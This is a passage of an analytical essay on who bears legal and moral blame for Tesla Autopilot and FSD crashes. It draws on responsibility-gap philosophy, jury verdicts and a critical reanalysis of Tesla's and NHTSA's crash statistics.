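The legal standard also suits individual acts better than statistical risks. Under Florida's definition of culpable negligence, which the Banner court applied, conduct must be "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". Suppose, hypothetically, that a flaw in a driving system causes one extra death per 500 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with the system on has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing or suffering such a death in a year. Among two million such drivers, there would be about 40 of these deaths a year, so the company selling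 the cars could be almost certain that some would occur, even though the chance for any one customer is very small.

That doesn't make every such company a criminal, because ordinary cars also kill people at a predictable rate. A prosecutor would need to show that the company knew of a particular danger, could readily have reduced it, and chose not to. This would be harder to prove for a 2019 crash than for a recent one, because NHTSA had closed its first Autopilot inquiry without finding a defect and did not describe a "critical safety gap" until 2024.

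### What three verdicts can show

Most of these cases involved some driver misconduct, whichever side won, so misconduct alone can't explain the results. The questions before the courts explain more. Tesla won when jurors considered its warnings to one distracted driver, and again when they considered only whether a car's steering had a manufacturing defect. It lost when jurors heard about months of recorded misuse and learned that Tesla could have limited the roads where Autopilot worked but didn't.

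No jury appears to have decided another Autopilot or FSD crash case since August 2025. Tesla won two trials and then lost one, but three verdicts are far too few to show that jurors' attitudes changed. Even if attitudes had stayed the same, a single loss in three trials would come last a third of the time by chance. The trials also took place under different laws and concerned different defects.

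Future verdicts will be hard to interpret too, because Tesla can influence which cases reach a jury. If it settles the cases it expects to lose, it may win most of the remaining trials, even if jurors are becoming less willing to put all the blame on drivers.

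## Who is morally responsible when a supervising driver fails

A court can decide who pays for a crash without deciding how much blame anyone deserves. It may order a company to pay for a defective design that no single employee chose, and a careless driver may pay nothing because nobody sued. Moral blame depends more on what people knew and what they could have done.

### What blame requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts, had control over what happened, and had a fair opportunity to act differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies similar conditions to people who operate machines.

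A driver using Autopilot knows in general that it makes mistakes, because Tesla tells every user to be ready to take over. A driver looking at a phone doesn't know that a truck is crossing the road, but that ignorance is a poor excuse, because the driver would have seen the truck by looking up. A false belief about the car can be a better excuse. After months in which Autopilot always braked, a sensible person could see a stopped car ahead and expect Autopilot to brake again.

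Whether the driver has control is harder to judge, because the driver can brake or steer at any moment but must first notice the need to. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that people who can intervene may still lack meaningful control. They may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or unable to tell what the system can do.

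A fair opportunity includes enough time to act. The table applies all three conditions to four kinds of driver.

| Driver | Knowledge | Control | Fair opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a phone for ten seconds | Available by looking up | Yes | Yes |
| Daydreams without realizing it | Only that errors can happen | Only after noticing the lapse | Doubtful |
| Watches the road but expects the car to brake | Sees the hazard, misjudges the car | Yes, until waiting uses up the time | Depends on when the car's failure becomes clear |
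| Gets control back half a second before impact | Too late to help | In name only | None at that point |

Someone can be blameworthy for an earlier choice even if they could no longer prevent the harm when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the standard example of a drunk driver who is too impaired to avoid a crash but who chose to drink before driving. Similarly, someone whose car has shut Autopilot off twenty times has good evidence that they supervise it badly, and deserves blame for switching it on again. A new owner who has never had a warning lacks that evidence.

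### The case against the driver

The driver chose to use Autopilot, accepted the notice, received reminders and could have looked up. Unlike Tesla's engineers, the driver could have braked the car in the last few seconds. The driver also gets most of the convenience, so it seems fair to expect some effort in return.

Blame is also useful because people who can regularly escape it have less reason to be careful, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. If drivers could always say that Autopilot had lulled them, some would count on that excuse and pay less attention.

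This is a convincing argument that many drivers are at fault, but it doesn't show that they alone are. Others may share the blame even if the driver had the last chance to prevent the crash. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and a pharmacist fails to catch it, the pharmacist had the last chance to protect the patient, but the doctor still made a serious mistake.

### The case against Tesla

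Tesla meets the same three conditions, in some ways more clearly than drivers do. Its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and federal regulators told the company in 2017 that long distractions were foreseeable. Tesla also had records of warnings and strikeouts from across its fleet, while a driver learns about inattention from only one car.

Tesla also had more control than any driver over the general problem. A driver can only supervise one car better, but in the 2023 recall Tesla changed the attention checks on about two million cars with a software update. It had years to act, while a driver has only seconds to respond when Autopilot misses a truck.

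It is hard to find one guilty person inside a carmaker. This is an example of the "problem of many hands" that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, which is older than artificial intelligence and affects any large organization. The difficulty is a much weaker defence for the company as a whole, because the company can arrange for the people who know about a danger to tell the people who can reduce it.

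### Why foreseeable misuse matters

A company that predicts customers will misuse its product isn't automatically responsible when they do. Carmakers know that some people will drive drunk, but few people would blame the maker of an ordinary car for a drunk driver's crash.

Autopilot differs from an ordinary car because its safety depended on drivers paying attention, and Tesla could predict that they sometimes wouldn't. When Autopilot misses a crossing truck, the driver's attention may be the only protection left, whereas an ordinary car's brakes don't stop working when the driver looks at a phone. Tesla was relying on attention it had good reason to think unreliable, which is worse than merely knowing that some customers behave badly.

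Responsibility also depends on how far the misuse departs from normal behaviour. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor is deliberately defeating a safeguard, and a maker that took reasonable steps against such tricks has a good defence. Looking away for too long, however, is common in every car. The maker bears more responsibility for leaving its design unchanged the more ordinary the lapse is and the cheaper it would have been to guard against.

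### Blame is not a fixed sum

When a court divides damages, any share assigned to Tesla reduces the driver's share, as in the Miami jury's 67% and 33% split. Arguments about Autopilot often assume that blame works the same way.

Suppose that cars on Autopilot miss 1,000 hazards that only the driver can deal with, and that drivers are watching in 980 of those cases. The other 20 end in crashes. There would have been no crashes if all the drivers had been watching. There would also have been none if Tesla had kept Autopilot off the roads where it missed those hazards and everyone had steered and braked normally. Each party could therefore have prevented 100% of the crashes. Shares of a sum of money can't add up to 200%, but these percentages can, because both parties could have prevented the same crashes.

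One party's conduct can still reduce the other's blame by providing an excuse. If Tesla leads a driver to believe falsely that the car will brake for a parked vehicle, the driver's mistake becomes more understandable. But the false belief excuses only the conduct it explains, so it doesn't excuse a driver who looks away while approaching a stop sign that he knows the car won't stop for.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

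Some philosophers worry about the opposite, that nobody will be to blame. In Matthias's account, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it is faulty. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes exactly how the machine will behave.

Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine did because nobody could predict or control it. In one example, a vehicle on Mars records what each stretch of ground looks like and how easy it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its own route and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the accident, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned since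 landing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the claim as a matter of degree, with less reason to hold people responsible when they have less control.

Most of the Autopilot crashes don't fit this description well. Tesla knew that Autopilot might not brake for a crossing truck, even though it could not have known where and when a car would meet one. That knowledge is enough to hold people responsible for deciding where customers could use Autopilot.

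Tesla tells owners in its manual that the list of conditions in which collision-avoidance features can fail is incomplete. By Matthias's reasoning about manuals, Tesla can't transfer full control to drivers this way, because they don't learn from the manual how the car will behave. Tesla should therefore keep some responsibility for failures in conditions the manual doesn't list.

FSD comes closer to creating a true responsibility gap, because Tesla warns that it can swerve suddenly even in normal conditions, and perhaps nobody could have predicted a particular swerve. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it is fair to blame a manager for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

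### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can be blamed for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The term compares a human operator, who protects the technology by absorbing the blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots didn't understand what was happening. French investigators included poor training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

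Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating because the system's design puts the operator in the position to be blamed, whoever the operator is. Operators aren't always blamed, though. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had wrongly indicated to operators that it had not delivered a dose, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes news at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it, as is usually the case in a fatal Tesla crash.

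They were also true of the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and the Volvo's own safety features were switched off while Uber's system was driving.

Elish quotes Elon Musk introducing Tesla's Autosteer in 2015 with the words "It's almost to the point where you can take your hands off". In the same announcement, Musk insisted that drivers were still responsible for whatever the car did.

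Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits some Autopilot crashes much better than others. A driver who gets control back half a second before impact and then takes all the blame is a clear example. A driver who has been reading messages for ten seconds had plenty of control, and it is fair to blame them. In practice, drivers have not taken all the blame, since federal investigators criticized Autopilot's design in all four of the Tesla crashes they reconstructed between 2016 and 2019. Elish's warning seems most accurate in criminal law, because prosecutors have charged drivers over deaths but have not charged Tesla.

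### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should stay in control of decisions to kill, but it wasn't clear what control meant when a machine selected the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control and suggested that they could also apply to cars.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. It has to do so in a range of situations, because a system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

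**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

At least one person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone may mean well, but nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent a disaster.

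They also hold that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must not make this check unreasonably difficult. A Level 2 driver would need to check whether they can supervise the car reliably. They have little chance of finding out if the car goes months without an error and its attention sensor counts a resting hand as attention.

### Tracking and tracing in the Key Largo crash

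Applying tracking to the Key Largo crash first requires deciding whose reasons mattered. George McGee, the driver, wanted to get home quickly without hurting anyone. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were beside a parked car at the junction, had an interest in not being hit. The public, through its traffic laws, required the Tesla to stop.

The car responded to McGee pressing the accelerator, but not to anything it had detected at the junction. It would have carried on in much the same way if the junction had been empty, so its behaviour did not depend on whether anyone was in danger.

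That alone doesn't violate the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply it to the human and the machine together. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to supply whatever response the car lacks, and McGee had braked at this junction dozens of times. On the night of the crash he was reaching for his phone, so neither he nor the car responded to the people ahead. The condition requires a system to respond on a sufficient number of occasions, and people can disagree about what number is sufficient. But McGee's 23 strikeouts in three months suggest the human half of the system had been unreliable for a long time.

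As for tracing, McGee accepted that driving safely was his job but believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Tesla knew that the software that had detected the parked car was only collecting data and could not brake, but it considered the driver responsible. This closely resembles the example of the commanders and the programmers.

On a looser reading, though, the crash can be traced to both McGee and Tesla's managers, because the definition only requires someone to be "in the position to understand". McGee could have read the manual, which warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles. Tesla's managers had received a federal recommendation in 2017 to limit the roads where Autopilot worked, so they could have foreseen that people would hold the company responsible.

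The looser reading is the better guide to blame, since someone who could easily have known better has a weak excuse. The stricter reading is more useful to engineers because it shows a bad division of labour, in which the people who understood the car's limits left the job of managing them to a customer who did not understand them.

### Is there really a gap?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, illustrated below with examples from Tesla. They argue that "responsibility" covers several different things and that a society can have one without the others, so gaps can remain even if drivers and designers are both answerable.

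| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | FSD swerves in a way that no driver or engineer could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in what happened | A driver can't explain why the car ran a red light |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to the public | NHTSA doesn't announce whether the 2023 recall worked |
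| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers know a limitation but treat it as the driver's problem |

They call people who dismiss the whole problem "deflationists". The most careful deflationist argument they discuss comes from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame but see nothing new or alarming in that. Bridges, for example, occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller say that society should reduce the total risk from a technology and minimize the risk to each person, with a tolerance for failure as low as is technically feasible. If society does both, they consider an accident without a culprit acceptable.

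Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this argument assumes what is in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for artificial intelligence. Letting technical experts set the threshold for reasonable care also gives them a decision that belongs partly to the public.

The objection is right about blame in most Autopilot crashes, because usually a driver looked away and the company could have designed the system better. Simpson and Müller's own standard also does little to excuse Tesla, since General Motors showed in 2017 that a carmaker could restrict such a system to suitable roads.

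The objection is much weaker against the other gaps. Tesla has withheld its descriptions of nearly all the crashes it reports to regulators, so outsiders can get few answers even when the company is clearly answerable. Paying damages doesn't fix this either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a company that can easily afford compensation may have little incentive to change.

### How drivers experience control

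Two studies have tried to connect these ideas to what drivers feel. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed usable transcripts of interviews with 99 users of FSD Beta. They searched for mentions of a driving task, such as braking, close to a word about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they treated as a measure of tracking.

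| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

These totals combine accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted, but in 13 of the 50 remarks about safety that described such a failure (26%), the driver felt safe anyway. Some were confident that they could take over easily, and one rested a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked for no reason. Others decided that the car's action was better than the one they had wanted.

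Feeling safe is therefore poor evidence that a car is under meaningful human control. Drivers who take every surprise as a sign of the car's superior judgment may be slow to intervene when the car is wrong. The numbers are small and depend on which keywords the researchers chose. They also reflect only whether the car follows the driver's wishes, so a car that goes 62 mph in response to the accelerator does well even if that speed conflicts with everyone else's interests.

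In their 2026 simulator experiment, George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the car could apply force to the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the car stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and resumed about a second after the driver let go. Participants did four runs in each mode, overtaking slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. The silent failure in each run steered the car towards a motorcyclist.

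Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. They also intervened more often, used less force and came less close to a collision. They seemed to feel more in control, though the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

The participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. They had been told beforehand that they needed to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues suggest that this was enough to make them accept responsibility, even where the system's limitations may have made it harder to fulfil. The researchers connect this with earlier work by Beckers and others, which found that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. If so, a driver's willingness to accept blame after a crash is weak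 evidence that the blame is fair.

The experiment was limited to participants aged 23 to 36 from a university community, who could not use the pedals. Only one of the 15 links that the researchers predicted between driving behaviour and feelings turned out as expected. Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control, the opposite of the prediction. The faster reactions with shared control are still relevant to Tesla, because Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and then shut off, which is closer to traded control. A manufacturer's steering design can therefore affect how well drivers supervise the car, a task they will be blamed for neglecting if they fail.

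### People who never agreed to the risk

Benavides Leon accepted no pop-up notice about Autopilot and got no convenience from it. The same is true of firefighters at a crash scene and the people in the Honda that a Tesla hit in Gardena. Passengers may not have agreed to the use of Autopilot either, and young children will not have read the manual.

Imposing a risk can be acceptable even if not everyone exposed to it has consented. Nobody asks pedestrians for permission before selling an ordinary car, and a rule requiring it would end driving. People tolerate ordinary traffic partly because most of them also drive, or benefit from others driving, and so impose similar risks on one another.

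This defence is weaker for the extra risk from an inattentive Autopilot user, because the driver gets to rest and Tesla earns revenue while pedestrians bear some of the danger. Even if driver assistance reduced crashes overall, a victim could still complain that Tesla had left out a cheap precaution that would have protected her. Simpson and Müller's second requirement, minimizing the risk to each person, supports that complaint.

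Bystanders also have a claim against the driver that Tesla's conduct can't cancel. A driver who was misled about Autopilot may have a grievance against Tesla, but still owed it to others to watch the road properly. The driver's acceptance of Tesla's terms may settle part of the dispute between the two of them, but Tesla can't use it against a bystander who never saw those terms.

### What regulators owe the public

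Since pedestrians can't negotiate with carmakers, public officials must decide on their behalf how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to the Uber crash. The safety driver could have braked, so the legal process treated her as the person in control. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities both deserve some blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

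NHTSA's position is different because American carmakers certify their own cars. No federal official had to approve Autopilot before Tesla sold it, so none had to explain why it was safe enough. But the agency did have to decide how to respond once people started dying, and it did not publicly conclude until 2024 that Tesla's controls were too weak.

Some regulatory delay is defensible, because restricting a new system after one or two crashes may block something useful, and NHTSA had less information about Tesla's cars than Tesla did. But that lack of information is also a reason to demand the data early and publish as much of it as possible. Road authorities have duties too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that making the environment safer, for example by separating automated vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, can help keep a machine under control. The state's task at Mountain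 View was simpler, since it only needed to repair a crash cushion.

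## Whether an overall safety benefit could justify the risk

Officials who decide how much risk the public should accept have to count the crashes a system prevents as well as those it causes. Autopilot's defenders argue that it prevents more than it causes. If a driver nods off, the system may prevent a crash by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but crash investigations don't include such cases.

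If they are right, strict attention checks could lead to more deaths by annoying people into switching the system off. Strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, could also do so. Suppose a system prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 20, a net saving of 80 lives. The company may face 20 lawsuits and get no credit for the 100 people saved, because nobody knows who they are, so it might reasonably stop selling the system. This is a more serious argument than the general worry about innovation that Tesla raised after the Florida verdict, but it depends on knowing how many deaths the system prevents.

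### Tesla's figures

In its report for the third quarter of 2025, apparently its latest on Autopilot, Tesla gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla compares Autopilot with the US average too, which makes it look about nine times safer. InsideEVs pointed out that Tesla's figures had worsened for three quarters in a row. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla stopped publishing for over a year and then edited the old data, which makes earlier figures hard to use as a baseline.

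Tesla publishes much more about FSD. *Article 39*, data Tesla prepared for European regulators, covers North American driving from January to October 2025. A "major collision" is one that deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The comparison group is manually driven Teslas with emergency braking and other active safety features.

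| Type of road | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Busy town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

The last row comes from adding up Tesla's counts, which are 382 collisions in 1.9 billion miles on FSD and 12,668 in 25 billion miles of manual driving. None of these figures describe Autopilot.

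### Why the comparison group matters

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions on FSD than with human drivers. Much of the gap between FSD and the average American driver has nothing to do with FSD. In Tesla's February 2026 update, people driving Teslas with FSD off had a major collision every 2.2 million miles, more than three times the 660,000 miles for US drivers overall, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

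Part of that advantage comes from how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla bases the US average on a federal estimate of all vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A car with a dented bumper counts if the other car was towed, but a Tesla in the same crash counts only if its own restraints deployed. But police never hear about many crashes, which makes the US average look better than it is. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate could be wrong in either direction.

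The age of the cars matters too. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many newer safety features. Among manually driven Teslas, those with active safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than the oldest ones without them. This difference, which involved no automated steering, is nearly as large as the 61% difference between FSD and manual driving.

The comparison within Tesla's fleet is fairer, but it still compares newer cars with a group that includes many older ones. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer. The manual group drove about 25 billion miles in ten months, which matches the 30 billion a year that Tesla reports for its whole US fleet, so it must include many cars with older hardware. Owners who pay for FSD may also differ as drivers from those who don't.

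The safety engineer Philip Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that people probably use FSD on easier miles. If the system disengages in sun glare, for example, the human drives the dangerous stretch, and any crash there may be counted under manual driving.

Koopman also objects to the five-second rule, because federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over six seconds before impact, Tesla records the crash as manual driving. A longer window would count that crash against FSD, but it would also count some crashes that the driver caused after taking over.

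These rates also shouldn't be credited to FSD alone, because they measure a car and a human working together. Tesla correctly tells European regulators that the rates are low partly because drivers can take over. Every time a driver catches one of FSD's mistakes, FSD's record improves. Tesla can't fairly use those interventions as evidence for its product and then blame only the driver when a driver fails to catch a mistake.

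### How highway driving can make a system look safer

Suppose people drive 100 million miles with a system and 100 million without it. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Highway miles | Highway crashes | Street miles | Street crashes | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 million | 8 | 60 million | 60 | 68 |
| With the system | 80 million | 20 | 20 million | 24 | 44 |

The system has a higher crash rate than manual driving on both highways (0.25 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.20) and streets (1.2, compared with 1.0). It appears to cut crashes by 35% overall only because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the system had covered the same roads as the manual drivers, it would have had 82 crashes.

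Road type alone can make a driving system look much safer than it is. Manually driven Teslas have 0.507 major collisions per million miles overall but only 0.213 on highways. A system that made no difference to safety, and that people used only on highways, would therefore look 2.4 times safer than manual driving. People use Autopilot largely on highways, but Tesla does not break down its headline Autopilot figure by road type, so readers cannot remove this effect.

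With FSD, one can remove most of it. On FSD, 63% of the miles were on highways, compared with 46% for manual driving. Let $w_i$ be the share of manual miles on each type of road, and $f_i$ and $m_i$ the collision rates there for FSD and manual driving. Then

$$\frac{\sum w_i f_i}{\sum w_i m_i} \approx \frac{0.262}{0.507} \approx 0.52.$$

So FSD's advantage shrinks from 61% to 48%. The claim of nine times fewer collisions has become a claim of about half as many.

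Half as many would still be a great achievement. But Tesla concedes that it didn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that its figures are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The figures make a benefit from FSD plausible but don't establish its size.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse if they blame the software for a rise in collisions caused by a change in where it is used. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42% in a year. At Tesla's 2025 rates, that change alone would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7%.

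### The 40 percent claim

The best-known statistic in Autopilot's favour comes from NHTSA. When it closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017, the agency reported that Teslas' crash rate fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. It used Tesla's data to compare the number of crashes in which airbags deployed per mile travelled before and after installation. Tesla cited the figure after the fatal Mountain View crash in 2018.

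Two footnotes should have made readers cautious. The rates covered all driving after Autopilot was installed, whether or not it was on. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before they got Autopilot, so the "before" and "after" groups were largely different cars. Tesla was also improving its emergency braking during the same period.

NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued for the underlying data and published a reanalysis in 2019. It found that many cars had no recorded mileage from before Autosteer was installed, and that the agency's method had in effect treated those miles as zero. This made the crash rate before installation look too high, because the crashes were counted but the miles were not. In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation.

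The reanalysis means that the 40% figure is not evidence of a safety benefit. It doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars with complete records were a small minority of the 43,781 in the investigation and may not have been typical.

### Emergency braking and lane centring

The phrase "driver assistance" covers features with very different safety records. *Classifying Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Activation from Multimodal Driving Data* cites statistics on 7.7 million vehicles in which cars with such features had 27% fewer forward collisions and 11% fewer lane-departure crashes. Because these figures combine different features, they can't show whether automated steering contributed to the reductions.

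The evidence for emergency braking is strong. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that forward collision warning alone cuts rear-end crashes by 27%, while Homendy cited a 50% cut for warning and automatic braking together. For every 100 rear-end crashes without either feature, there would be 73 with the warning and 50 with both, so adding braking prevents nearly a third of the crashes that would still happen with the warning alone.

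Researchers have looked for a similar gain from partial automation and not found one. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different features. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer such claims, and adding automated steering brought no statistically significant further reduction, according to CleanTechnica (2024).

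HLDI's records don't include the type of road, so a benefit on highways could be hidden by thousands of car park scrapes. Cicchino (2024) looked for such a benefit in the same models and did not find a lower crash rate with partial automation. She used police reports from 17 states and, as AutoInformed explains, counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on the kinds of road where people are supposed to use these systems. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

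That goes slightly beyond the evidence. Neither study had data showing whether the system was on. If partial automation cut crashes by 20% while in use, and drivers used it for 30% of their highway miles, the overall reduction would be only 6%, which would be easy to miss. The cars were also old, and none were Teslas. Given these studies, a large benefit from that generation of systems is unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, and they provide little evidence about FSD.

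In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB took a similar position on Level 2 systems, including hands-free ones. It accepted the benefits of collision warning and emergency braking but called the benefits of Level 2 systems "more questionable". It wanted regulators to weigh any extra benefit against the added risk of distraction.

The distinction between emergency braking and Autosteer badly weakens the argument that the lives Autopilot saves justify its risk. Emergency braking works whether or not Autosteer is on, so a court or regulator could restrict Autosteer without losing any of the benefit of emergency braking. Unless automated steering itself saves lives, Tesla's lawyers cannot fairly argue that restricting it would lead to more deaths.

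### Crashes that never reach the statistics

Tesla learns of crashes mainly through automatic alerts sent over the mobile network, which require a signal and an antenna that survives the impact. NHTSA found in 2024 that these alerts largely covered crashes in which an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device had fired. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag. The agency also found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no alert.

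These gaps matter less when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, because the same kinds of crashes are missing from both groups. But some kinds of crashes are more likely to be missing than others. The most violent ones can destroy the antenna. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car enough to set off an airbag, although some cars have a hood that fires to protect the person. The statistic is therefore likely to be least complete for people outside the car, who have the strongest claim to protection.

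Tesla is still better at finding crashes than its rivals, and this makes it look worse in federal records. The NTSB counted 2,439 Tesla reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Ford filed 35, and it learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened. A company that doesn't look for crashes will have few to report, so these totals are not a sound basis for ranking manufacturers.

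Rising crash totals are no better as a measure of safety, because people are also using FSD far more. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* counts 1,043 Tesla crashes in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. On Hardware 4 cars, FSD mileage in the first ten months of 2025 was about 4.5 times that of the same months in 2024.

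Outsiders could learn more from the individual reports if Tesla redacted them less heavily. On 22 August 2026, a Model Y crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman. Police said the driver had lost control, and news coverage didn't mention driver assistance. In October, Lambert matched the crash to a federal filing in which Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported similar matches.

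"Engaged" here means that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it may have had nothing to do with these deaths. The redactions keep the public from finding out whether it did, which is bad for the victims' families and also for Tesla if its system didn't cause the crashes.

### Would a net benefit excuse an avoidable defect?

Suppose further research shows that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. Say a group of drivers would have 100 serious crashes driving manually and 80 with the system, and a cheap improvement to its attention checks would reduce that to 70. Preventing 20 crashes wouldn't excuse the ten that the improvement could have avoided. Similarly, a hospital that saves hundreds of patients is still responsible for one who dies because nobody sterilized an instrument.

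The net-benefit defence is mistaken to compare Autopilot only with manual driving. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to ban the system, but whether its design is defective should be judged against the best version Tesla could reasonably have sold. American regulators already work this way. Koopman notes that a vehicle with an acceptable overall crash rate can still need a recall for a specific dangerous behaviour. NHTSA found Autopilot defective without calculating whether it saved lives overall.

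The defence is much better when the improvement would drive people away. If the system prevents $B$ crashes, the improvement would prevent another $D$, and a share $q$ of users would go back to ordinary manual driving because of it, the improvement is worthwhile as long as

$$(1-q)(B+D) > B, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{D}{B+D}.$$

In this example, $B$ is 20 and $D$ is 10, so the improvement would save lives unless more than a third of users stopped using the system. A very irritating alarm might make that many people stop, but it is hard to imagine the single-pull setting from the 2023 recall doing so. That setting could have been the default on every car.

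Limits on where people can use the system are harder to judge. If Tesla's figures are right, FSD's largest safety advantage is on main through roads, some of which have crossing traffic, so confining it to highways might lead to more deaths. Nobody has published similar figures for Autopilot, which couldn't reliably detect crossing vehicles.

Under a liability rule like Florida's, a company pays only when a defect was a substantial cause of the crash, so it can reduce what it owes by fixing defects, without giving up the product.

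### Who should have to prove it

Tesla should have to prove the benefit it claims, because it makes money from the claim and holds nearly all the evidence. Senator Markey's office made a similar point in a letter to NHTSA, arguing that statements as broad as Tesla's suggest the company has rigorous data to support them.

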